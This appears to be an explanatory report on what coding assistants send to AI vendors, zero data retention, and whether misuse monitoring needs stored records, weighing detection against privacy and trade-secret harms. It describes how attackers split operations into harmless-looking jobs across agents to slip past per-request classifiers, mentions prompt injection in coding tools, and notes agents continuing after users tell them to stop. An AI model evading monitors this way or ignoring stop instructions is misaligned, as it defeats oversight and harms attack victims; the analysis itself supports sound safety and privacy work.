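# Privacy and trade-secret costs of monitoring developers' code for AI misuse

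## What does a coding assistant send to its vendor, and who can see it?

A coding assistant is an AI tool that reads, writes and runs code for a developer, often taking many steps after a single instruction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. The developer runs a program on their own machine, but the language model behind it runs on the servers of a vendor, the company that operates the model. The assistant has to send the vendor whatever the model needs to read, which for a company that writes software means its source code.

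Vendors check this traffic for misuse such as hacking with safety classifiers, automated systems that score text for signs of prohibited use. Some misuse shows only when the vendor compares many requests, which usually requires keeping records. Many companies, however, buy these tools under zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual arrangement in which the vendor does not store prompts and outputs after returning the response. The contracts include exceptions, chiefly for legal duties and suspected misuse. It is still unclear how much less misuse a vendor detects when it keeps or reads less of its customers' code.

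### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a web service logs users out with an error whenever it renews their login, and a developer asks the assistant to fix this. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes such a session in Claude Code, with representative token counts. A token is the unit of text a model processes, very roughly four characters, so the kilobyte sizes below are estimates.

| Step | What it adds to the traffic | Tokens | Rough size |
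|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Standing instructions, project notes, names of available tools, details of the machine | 7,850 | 31 KB |
| Instruction | The developer's one sentence | 45 | 0.2 KB |
| Opening files | The contents of four source and test files | 6,900 | 28 KB |
| Project rules | Company coding rules that load along with those files | 670 | 3 KB |
| Search | Matches for one term across the codebase | 600 | 2 KB |
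| Model's replies | An analysis, edits to two files, notes from a formatting tool | 2,020 | 8 KB |
| Running the tests | Terminal output, including any error messages | 1,200 | 5 KB |
| Closing summary | The model's report to the developer | 400 | 2 KB |
| Total | | 19,685 | 79 KB |

The developer typed 45 of these tokens. The rest come from a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how it works in Codex. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is an instruction to open a file or run a command. The program on the developer's machine carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. So a file's contents leave the machine when the model issues a tool call to read it. The developer may hardly notice. In Anthropic's example, the terminal shows a one-line notice that the assistant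 has read the main login file, but not the 2,400 tokens the file contains.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can access files in the project directory, files elsewhere with the developer's permission, and the recent history of changes, and it can run any command the developer could. The commands matter as much as the files. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers and found that more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands (commands typed at a terminal).

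Passwords and access keys can reach the vendor in the same way. The model may open a configuration file that contains a key, or a failing program may print one in its error log, and the key then goes to the vendor as part of the tool output. A key is typically only a few dozen characters long, but it makes a request much more sensitive. Error logs copied from a live service may also contain customers' names or addresses. Anthropic's *Data usage*, in a copy from May 2026, describes a filter that removes known key patterns from transcripts that users volunteer after a satisfaction survey. It describes no such filter for the ordinary requests of a session, and even the volunteered transcripts contain unredacted source code.

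The table counts each item once, but the assistant sends most of them many times. The model keeps no memory between requests, so every request must include the conversation so far. If each tool call in the bug fix takes its own request, the session takes nine requests, the first with about 7,900 tokens and the ninth with about 19,300. Together they total roughly 130,000 tokens, more than six times the content of the session, and the main login file is sent eight times.

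Most real sessions send much more than this example. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week of June 2026. The median session had 15 model calls and 13 tool calls, and a typical call sent 68,000 tokens and got 247 back. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, in which the median step carried about 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones. Chatting about code exposes far less. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on fixing real bugs from public projects. These tasks used, on average, about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about a coding problem, largely because the agent repeatedly sends the same material to the model.

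Claude Code also sends operational statistics, which Anthropic says contain no code or file paths. When a developer runs a session in Anthropic's cloud instead of on a laptop, the service clones the entire repository onto a machine that Anthropic manages, so the exposure goes well beyond the files the model opens.

### What happens to the data at the vendor

Encryption protects the request in transit, but the model runs on readable text, so the vendor's servers decrypt it. They hold the text in memory, turn it into tokens, run the model and return the output. This happens under every contract, including those with zero data retention (ZDR).

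The servers also keep temporary caches. Because each request repeats the previous one and adds a little, the vendor saves the model's intermediate calculations for the repeated part and reuses them. This makes the repetition cheaper but, as *FlowPlan* (2026) points out, does not reduce the number of tokens processed. The cache contains arrays of numbers computed from the text. As of November 2026, OpenAI may store these arrays in encrypted form on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours; Anthropic, according to its *API and data retention*, holds them in memory for a set time and deletes them promptly afterwards. Both companies allow these caches under ZDR.

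Application state is data that the vendor stores because a feature would not work without it, such as an uploaded file or a conversation that the customer wants to resume by its identifier. A tool maker can often avoid it. OpenAI's developer interface lets a tool refer back to an earlier response without resending it, but Bolin explains that Codex did not use this option as of January 2026, mainly so that requests would stay self-contained and work under ZDR. The heavy resending in the bug fix is thus partly a result of not storing data at the vendor. OpenAI does keep a ZDR customer's decryption key, though not the data, which lets its servers read encrypted reasoning that the customer's machine sends back.

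Vendors use abuse-monitoring logs to find and investigate misuse. OpenAI's logs may contain prompts, responses, and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. By default, OpenAI generates these logs for all API use and keeps them for up to 30 days. Zero data retention (ZDR) excludes the customer's content from the logs.

The vendor still has classifier results and other metadata. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, in order to enforce its usage policy. Other metadata includes the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues studied Copilot using only records of this kind under anonymised identifiers, without prompts, source code or tool arguments. They could still link events across tables, count the sessions that one user ran at the same time and sort users into five types. Their work shows that a vendor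 can connect sessions without storing code. It doesn't show that metadata alone can identify an attacker, since they were studying server load.

### Scanning, storage, human review and training

When people ask whether a vendor "looks at" their code, they may mean any of four things. Automated scanning means software scores the text. Storage, or retention, means a copy remains after the response is sent. Human review means a person reads the text, usually after a classifier has flagged it. Training means the vendor uses the text to adjust a model.

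Any of these can occur without most of the others. A classifier can scan a request in memory and keep only a score, which is roughly what happens when a ZDR customer's traffic raises no flags. A vendor can also store text that nobody reads. OpenAI reserves the right, with written notice, to move specific ZDR customers to an arrangement in which it stores encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Under another arrangement, for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may store and read what its classifiers flag. Neither arrangement changes OpenAI's rule on training. Since March 2023 it has trained on data from its developer interface only if the customer opts in, though by default it stores that data for up to 30 days.

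Safety review and training sometimes overlap. On Anthropic's consumer accounts, which individuals buy for themselves, a conversation flagged for safety review may be used to train models for the company's safeguards team, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The policy for business customers is different. Vendors advertise promises about training most readily, but a company that has secured one still has to ask who stores its code and who may read it.

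### Who stands between the developer and the model

Up to five parties can handle data from one session: the developer, the employer that usually owns the code, the maker of the tool, a cloud company that resells access to the model, and the model's vendor. One company often fills several roles, as Anthropic does when a customer buys Claude Code directly from it and Anthropic is both tool maker and vendor.

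On GitHub, the company that provides the coding assistant is often not the one that made the model. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions of agents that run on GitHub's own cloud. Nearly all used GitHub's Copilot agent, but the underlying model was one of Anthropic's Claude models in 56.4% of sessions and one of OpenAI's GPT models in 17.5%. The model was unrecorded in a quarter of sessions. GitHub's log of each session contains the prompt, the model's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. Anyone can read these logs on the project's page if the repository is public, so the researchers could collect them without asking the developers. They collected nothing from private repositories.

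Using the same model through a cloud reseller can change which company is responsible for the data and which terms apply. European data-protection law calls the party that handles personal data on another's behalf the processor. As of November 2026, Anthropic describes itself as the processor when customers reach Claude through its own interface, Microsoft Foundry or one of the two versions on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and the other Google version, the cloud provider is the processor and its retention rules apply.

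Employers may also be able to read their developers' sessions. Anthropic offers business customers a compliance interface with transcripts of Claude Code sessions from their employees' machines, and it stores these for six years by default, though not for sessions under ZDR. The developer's machine also keeps a plain-text copy for 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that if a developer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, the employer's ZDR arrangement does not cover the session, even if the code belongs to the employer.

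### One request, one session, many sessions

A vendor can check a single request, all the requests in one session, or activity across many sessions and accounts. How much data it must store for each kind of check depends on the resending described above.

A classifier can check a single request while the text is in memory, so the check requires no storage. For a short session, this comes close to session-wide monitoring, which checks all of a session's requests together. In the bug fix, for example, the ninth request contains the whole session except the closing summary.

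In longer sessions, a single request may not contain the whole conversation, for two reasons. The first is compaction. When the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the assistant replaces it with a summary, and later requests no longer include the full file contents and command outputs. In the Copilot data of Liu and colleagues, compaction occurred in only 7.8% of sessions but affected 44% of all tokens, so the heaviest users are the ones whose latest request omits most of what came before. The second is that assistants hand work to subagents, helper agents that have their own conversations. Baumann and colleagues found at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. In Anthropic's example, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The vendor still receives those files, but in requests separate from the main conversation.

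To check such a session as a whole, the vendor has to keep something from one request to the next, if only for a few hours (a tenth of the Copilot sessions lasted about three hours or longer). Even storage this brief seems to count as retention under Anthropic's terms. Anthropic lists one feature as not eligible for ZDR even though it keeps a conversation encrypted in memory, never writes it to disk and deletes it within an hour of last use. By that standard, a buffer of readable text for session-wide checks would also fall outside ZDR, while a running risk score might not.

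Resending the conversation doesn't help with monitoring across sessions, because each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh conversation, apart from some notes that the assistant saves on the developer's machine. If someone spreads a piece of work over several days or several accounts, no single request contains all of it. Cross-session monitoring therefore needs a stored record, which could be the full text, a classifier's scores or only metadata.

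## What misuse can be seen only by looking across requests?

Vendors want such a record because some attacks consist of steps that look harmless one at a time. In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). A system administrator might ask any of these things, but Houze said that someone looking at the conversations together might recognise an attempted cyberattack (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

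Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about who should hold customers' data, but both say that some misuse can be seen only by looking across requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that the most sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts, so a vendor can't reliably detect it by analysing each interaction and then discarding the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives similar reasons. People may probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or present a threat as routine research, and an agent may keep working after its user has told it to stop. OpenAI took this position even though it stood to gain from customers who disliked Anthropic's storage rule, and so had a motive to claim that single-request checks were enough. However, it was also announcing a product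 that checks across requests.

### What the latest request already shows

Both companies speak of attacks that span several requests or interactions, but that wording does not distinguish requests in one session from requests in different sessions. Requests in one session usually include the earlier conversation, while a vendor can usually connect requests from different sessions only with a stored record.

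The vendors' technical documentation confirms that each request includes the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface "stateless" and tells developers to send the full conversation history each time. OpenAI also treats each request as independent unless the customer's software refers to a response or conversation that OpenAI has stored. So if the person in Houze's example had asked both questions in one conversation, the second request would have included the first question, and a safety classifier could have evaluated them together in memory. Linking the questions requires storage only because Houze put them in separate conversations.

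| Situation | What the latest request contains | What the vendor must keep to see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One short session | The conversation so far | Nothing |
| A long session after the assistant has shortened its history | A summary or encrypted item in place of earlier turns | A result from a check made before the shortening |
| Several subagents working in parallel | One subagent's conversation | Something that links the subagents' requests |
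| A new session the next day | The new conversation and any notes the user's machine reloads | A record tied to the account |
| Several accounts | One account's share of the work | A record that links the accounts |

OpenAI could still check a long conversation for misuse when compacting it, because its servers receive the full conversation just before they shorten it. Compaction can replace earlier turns with an encrypted item that people aren't meant to read, and the customer's software may then drop everything before that item. A classifier could check the conversation before it is shortened and pass on only a score, which would take far less storage than the full text.

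A resent history is also only as reliable as the software that sends it. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier replies in the history need not have come from Claude. The vendor's own record would show what its model actually received and returned.

### The published cases

Three Anthropic reports describe the cases most relevant to coding assistants: *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The last covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

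| Operation | Published | Scale | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion with Claude Code | August 2025 | At least 17 organisations in a month | Not stated |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage with Claude Code | November 2025 (detected mid-September) | About 30 targets, a handful of successful intrusions | The sustained activity triggered detection |
| Espionage and exploit development by Chinese-speaking operators | September 2026 | About 50 organisations | Not stated |
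| Extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group | September 2026 | Several groups of attackers; one used a stolen key for about three weeks | Not stated |
| Political hacking by one French-speaking person | September 2026 (active in spring) | 42 targets, internal access to at least 14 | Not stated |

In the extortion case of August 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to enter networks, steal data and write ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. The attacker kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code used as context for every interaction. Anthropic reports that this file contained detailed attack methods and a scheme for choosing targets, so a classifier could have detected much of the plan from almost any single request. The case is good evidence that criminals use coding assistants for serious attacks,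 but it doesn't do much to show that a vendor has to store traffic to notice them.

The espionage campaign supports the vendors' argument much better. The attackers' software divided each operation into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software combined the results from many sessions and never gave the agents the overall plan, so even a complete check of one agent's conversation would not have revealed it.

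Anthropic writes that it detected the campaign because of "the sustained nature of the attack", but does not specify which measurement led to the detection. At its peak the operation made thousands of requests, several per second, and a vendor can see pace and volume in metadata even when it stores no prompts. Anthropic later also used metadata to estimate that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the tempo, the number of requests and patterns of activity. Other parts of the ten-day investigation probably needed the text itself. For example, Anthropic notified affected organisations, whose names it most likely found in the prompts and tool outputs.

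Advocates of cross-session monitoring now cite the operation against roughly 50 organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, uses it to illustrate what older safeguards for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers can miss because they screen requests one at a time. In that operation, a lead agent handed work to many subagents in parallel, and the operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and instructions between sessions so they could resume where they had stopped.

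Those saved notes weaken the case somewhat, because if an assistant loads a list of targets and stolen passwords at the start of a session, the first request contains a good deal of the campaign's history. But the notes may not have linked the operation's separate lines of work. In one, the operators looked for unknown flaws in network and security products, testing them on copies in their own lab. In another, they tried to break into the same products at government organisations. The first resembles the security research that companies do every day. A vendor that could link the two would understand both much sooner.

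Anthropic found similar evidence when it compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Every observation fitted an existing category. The highest-risk actors stood out because they used AI agents that planned and carried out sequences of these techniques on their own, which the catalogue did not yet cover. A classifier that recognises individual techniques can therefore miss what makes an operation dangerous, although checking a whole session might catch the sequence if it all happened in that session.

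### Attacks through a legitimate customer's account

Vendors can investigate companies before offering them ZDR, but this is a weak reason to monitor those companies less, because someone else could steal their credentials. An API key is a string of characters that identifies the customer making a request, and anyone who has the string can use it.

One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. Anthropic reports that the keys came from customers' own systems or from places where customers had exposed them, and that the attackers did not break into Anthropic. The thieves got free computing power, and the vendor's records attributed their activity to the keys' legitimate owners.

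Anthropic ties zero data retention to the organisation whose key a request uses, so a thief with a stolen key would presumably get that organisation's privacy terms, even though Anthropic approved only the owner and knows nothing about the thief.

Comparing an account's requests over time is especially useful. Suppose an account has spent a year on payroll software and one night starts testing passwords at a hospital. A classifier might flag the new requests by themselves, but they could come from an authorised security test. The account's history makes it much more likely that someone has stolen the account. Anthropic said in its September 2026 announcement that stolen enterprise credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

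A vendor could build this history without source code by recording each account's usual hours, volume and broad type of work. Anthropic already uses metadata in this way against illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. In the largest such campaign it has measured, which it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak. Anthropic looks for such networks by checking metadata for irregular activity and by running classifiers built to recognise such extraction. It has not published how much each method contributes.

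Anthropic has not said which terms applied to the accounts, so there are two ways to interpret the three weeks and the month. If the owners of the stolen keys had ZDR, the delay would be evidence of what a vendor misses without records. If Anthropic was storing the traffic all along, the delay would show that storage alone doesn't lead to quick detection.

### How weak signals add up

A simple calculation shows why even faint signals can be worth combining. The numbers in it are hypothetical. Suppose that one account in about 100,000 is being misused, so the prior odds of misuse are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that an attacker is twice as likely as a legitimate developer to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds, provided that it is independent evidence. After *n* requests:

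odds of misuse = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ

| Independent signals | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% |
| 10 | About 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 17 | About 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 20 | About 10 to 1 | 91% |

A vendor that acted on a single request would be wrong almost every time, but 20 independent requests make misuse very likely. If those 20 requests arrive in 20 short sessions, a system that keeps no record between sessions evaluates each one as if it were the only one.

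The combined odds depend on how many of the signals are independent. If the 20 requests contain only ten independent signals, the odds stay near 1 to 100. Coding assistants often produce repeated signals. An agent may retry a failing command ten times, which creates ten suspicious requests but little more evidence than the first. Resent history can also cause the same signal to be counted more than once. In the bug fix described earlier, the assistant sent the main login file eight times. If one line in that file had looked suspicious, a system that scored every request separately and multiplied the results would have raised the odds 256-fold instead of doubling them.

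Several suspicious signals can also share an innocent cause. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems, and the testers' requests may look just like an attacker's. Suppose there are 100 authorised testers for every attacker. If both send the same requests, the odds that a suspicious account belongs to an attacker remain 1 to 100, whether the vendor sees 20 requests or 2,000. To tell them apart, the vendor needs other information, such as whether the owner of the targeted system gave permission. This is one reason why error rates and checks on customers' identity matter.

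A provider can keep the running odds without keeping the code, because the odds are one number per account. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers but has not said whether it adds them up across sessions. OpenAI states that its existing ZDR-compatible systems evaluate each interaction individually.

A serious weakness of stored scores is that the vendor can't revise them. After the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that kind of activity. A vendor with 30 days of stored text could run a new classifier over it to look for other attackers who had behaved the same way. With only the old scores, the vendor would have to wait for those attackers to repeat the behavior.

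### Did stored records expose these attacks?

The public evidence does not show that they did. Anthropic's reports on these hacking cases never mention whether an account had ZDR, and OpenAI's announcement contains no actual case. Neither company has published how much of the misuse it finds comes from ZDR accounts.

There is reason to expect little misuse from accounts with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic enables ZDR for Claude Code only on request and after checking that the customer qualifies, so a criminal who registers under a false name would have trouble getting it. Misuse is more likely to involve stolen keys or dishonest employees. But the lack of published cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because a vendor that keeps less of an account's traffic is less likely to find misuse in it.

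The cases are also a poor match for the models that Anthropic's retention rule covers. Since 9 June 2026 the company has required 30-day retention for its Covered Models, meaning Mythos-class models (which include Claude Fable) and any later ones with similar capabilities. All the hacking in the September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic calls its approach conservative in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* and cites the greater capabilities of these models. That is a reasonable ground for precaution, since a stronger model could do more damage before anyone noticed, but it is a forecast that the published cases can't confirm.

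Vendors also find misuse through sources outside their own logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner. Public reporting led it to many of the accounts North Korean workers were using to hold remote jobs under false pretences, and information from private partners led it to more.

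A tip is much more useful to a vendor that has kept the traffic. If a victim reports a break-in two weeks later, stored records may show what the attacker took, who else was a target and which other accounts took part. Without them, the vendor can watch the account only from that day on. Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows this monitoring, since Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, but it removes the record from before the first flag. The published cases support storage more as an aid to investigation than as a way to first detect misuse.

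Records are also less useful when an attack moves quickly. In one of the ShinyHunters breaches, bulk theft at an enterprise software company followed first access within hours. In another, a single stolen developer token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Linking sessions overnight would be too late for those victims, although it could protect later ones, and interrupting the first theft would require a check that runs while the model is working.

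The distillation cases give the best published example of what such checks can do. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic reports that its cyber safeguards degraded these attempts until Zhipu gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose protections Zhipu's staff considered weaker. Anthropic also says safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker. But both models had strong safeguards and, by default, 30-day retention, so their record can't show what either measure achieves alone. The September report also covers less than three months of Fable's availability.

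In an August 2026 risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span requests. But in September it let eligible customers use Fable without retention until its replacement system was ready. The company must have considered the added risk from those customers tolerable for some months, perhaps because it knew who they were and could still block requests as they arrived.

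Neither vendor has published how many more attacks it detects with stored records than it would without them. Anthropic could probably measure this with data it already holds, because it may keep flagged traffic for up to two years. It could replay the known campaigns through three versions of its monitoring: one that reads single requests, one that reads whole sessions, and one that links sessions and accounts. With each version set to produce the same number of false alarms, the results would show which campaigns it could detect only with stored records and how many days of warning the records added.

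## How could a company be harmed when a vendor keeps its code?

The stored traffic that helps a vendor investigate an attack is also a copy of its customers' code that the customers don't control. Many companies treat that code as a trade secret, which has value only while competitors don't know it.

Companies worried about this well before coding assistants became agents. In April 2023, Korean media reported that several Samsung employees had given sensitive data to ChatGPT. According to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023), one reportedly pasted in confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to get minutes. At the time, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models. On 1 May, Samsung told staff to stop using such programs for work and warned that they could be fired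 for violations. It later described the ban as temporary. Samsung had lost control of the code, but Gordon reports no sign that a competitor obtained it.

Samsung now buys the tools it once banned, under business contracts. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced in June that all Samsung employees in Korea, and its device division worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, with controls over users, access and data. The device division also chose Claude and Google's Gemini Enterprise after a pilot with about 2,500 employees. According to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*, Samsung is planning separate policies for different roles and a security framework to manage the risk.

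Such a company has accepted that a vendor will receive its code, so its risk depends on what happens to the code afterwards. For each way the company could be harmed, the table shows what creates the risk and how much zero data retention (ZDR) helps, not counting the exceptions in ZDR contracts.

| Route to harm | What creates the risk | What ZDR changes |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the vendor or a contractor | Mainly retention | Removes the archive, but not the live traffic |
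| Misuse by staff | Human review and other access to text | Leaves much less to read |
| Keys and unpatched flaws in the code | Transmission; retention prolongs the risk | Shortens the exposure |
| Court-ordered preservation | Retention | Leaves no content to preserve |
| Government demands | Mainly retention | Leaves little past content to hand over |
| Use by a vendor that competes with the customer | Retention, human review or training | Removes the stored copy, though the customer must trust that this is so |

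### A breach of the vendor or its contractors

An intruder in a vendor's systems can copy the stored logs and any code that arrives before the intrusion ends. If the vendor keeps traffic for 30 days and the intruder stays for five, they can steal 35 days of code. If the vendor keeps nothing, they can steal at most five days' worth, and they have to capture it while the servers are processing it, which is usually harder than copying a database.

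AI companies have had security failures. In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 of its own source files, containing more than 500,000 lines of code, for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*. Proofpoint's *Anthropic Leak and Mercor AI Attack* attributes the leak to human error. Value The Markets also reports that a group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model and used it continuously. These incidents involved Anthropic's own code and model, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the company protects customers' data.

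Attackers can also reach a vendor's data through its contractors. Mercor, a start-up that collects training data for AI companies, was breached after attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the breach exposed sensitive customer data and training information. Meta stopped working with Mercor afterwards. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), the stolen material included data that Mercor was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This is a different kind of data from coding-assistant traffic.

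Vendors use many outside companies to process customer data. OpenAI's list of them, dated 2 June 2026, has 19 entries, 17 of which cover its developer interface (API). Zero data retention (ZDR) removes three of the 17: a data warehouse, an infrastructure service and a content moderation platform. The other 14 include six cloud infrastructure providers, which OpenAI needs even if it stores nothing.

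Some attacks steal code without accessing the vendor's records. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them, for example by leaking data or running malicious code. Fortune (2025) reported critical weaknesses of this kind in coding tools from Amazon, Cursor, GitHub and Google. Amazon said that an attempt to alter its tool's code had not affected any customer resources. Zero data retention (ZDR) does not protect against these attacks, because the data leaks while the assistant is working.

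### Misuse by staff

A vendor's employee or contractor with permission to read flagged code could copy it, sell details of a security weakness found in it, or remember an unusual method and use it in their next job. The owner would still have the code, so they would probably never learn of the theft unless the vendor noticed it. This risk is inferred from who can read the code, not from a documented theft.

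*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that Anthropic's approved reviewers can read flagged content and that their access is recorded. Recording access discourages casual snooping and helps investigators afterwards, but it offers less protection against a reviewer who has a legitimate reason to open a file and then misuses its contents.

Some of OpenAI's reviewers work for other companies. OpenAI lists TaskUs, with staff in the Philippines, and Accenture, with staff in the Philippines, the United States and Canada, as moderators of content from its API and ChatGPT Business. They may receive samples that OpenAI's models have flagged, which the moderation platform keeps only during the review. The list exempts ZDR traffic from that platform but has no matching exemption for TaskUs or Accenture. Both companies may stay on the list because they also provide customer support,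 where they see only what the customer chooses to share.

### Keys and unpatched flaws

Anyone can use a stolen access key, whereas proprietary code is useful mainly to people who understand the product. Software can search millions of lines of stolen logs for strings formatted like keys within minutes. In the earlier ShinyHunters case, a single stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems, although Anthropic's account does not show that the token came from a vendor's logs.

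An unpatched flaw can be just as valuable to a thief. When a company asks an assistant to audit its own product, the session may contain the vulnerable code, an explanation of the flaw and a working test that exploits it, which together are most of what an attack requires.

The danger from a leaked key or security flaw depends on how long the vendor stores the code compared with how long the company takes to respond. If a company replaces its keys every week, most of the keys in a 30-day log no longer work, but if it never replaces them, even the oldest is dangerous. A flaw stays useful to an attacker until the company has fixed it and its customers have installed the fix, which can take months. A company can cancel a leaked key, but it has no similar remedy once a competitor has learned its algorithm.

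Deleting logs also doesn't protect keys stored on the developer's own machine. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026), another machine-written entry, describes flaws in Cursor that let attackers run code on developers' machines and reach API keys and session tokens. Some were still unresolved in April 2026.

### The 2025 preservation order against OpenAI

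A lawsuit can stop a vendor from deleting customers' data even if those customers have nothing to do with the dispute. In the best-documented example, The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for training its models on the newspaper's work without payment. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for copyright violations.

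The order required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. OpenAI normally removed API content and chats that users had deleted within 30 days, but now it had to store both indefinitely. OpenAI asked the court to reconsider or narrow the order, and the court refused within days, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI then appealed.

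According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to API customers without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The last group matters most here, because outside toolmakers use the API to connect their coding assistants to OpenAI's models. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers using ZDR.

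The order required OpenAI to stop deleting its logs. It did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never logged their prompts and answers. OpenAI does store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, for as long as the customer's administrators choose, but the judge clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded them. Unlike ZDR customers, Enterprise customers therefore depended on the judge's view of what the case needed.

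The duty ended by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September. There were two main limits:

- OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.
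- It also had to go on preserving new logs from accounts associated with about 90 web domains, most of them news sites, wherever the requests came from.

On 22 October 2025, OpenAI said it still held some user data from April to September. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and OpenAI was not handing it to the newspaper or the court "at this time". The data begin in April, a month before the order, presumably because OpenAI still had about 30 days of earlier logs when the order arrived. If so, its ordinary retention period determined how much earlier data the order could cover.

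The order harmed API customers because content they expected to be deleted after 30 days stayed in storage for months longer, where a breach or another legal demand could reach it. The order did not make anyone's code public or give it to the newspaper.

### Government demands

Police and other authorities can also demand stored data. ZURB's *your vendors are uploading more than you think* notes that an American company's promise not to sell app users' data doesn't protect that data from a subpoena. A promise not to train on source code doesn't protect the code from one either. Encryption helps only if the vendor can't obtain the key.

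This may worry companies outside the United States more, since an American vendor could receive an order from a government they don't answer to. ZDR greatly reduces the past data a vendor can hand over. It may not protect future traffic, because OpenAI's promise that no employee can read ZDR traffic excludes access required by federal law, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The risk to source code is an inference from these legal powers. The case against OpenAI shows that an American court can change a vendor's deletion schedule, but the demand in that case came from private plaintiffs, not the government.

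### A vendor that competes with its customer

Some vendors work in the same field as their customers. For example, GitHub's Copilot competes with Claude Code, but more than half of the Copilot cloud sessions described earlier ran on Claude models. A customer may suspect that such a vendor has learned from its work, and a dispute in biology in autumn 2026 shows how hard this is to confirm or rule out.

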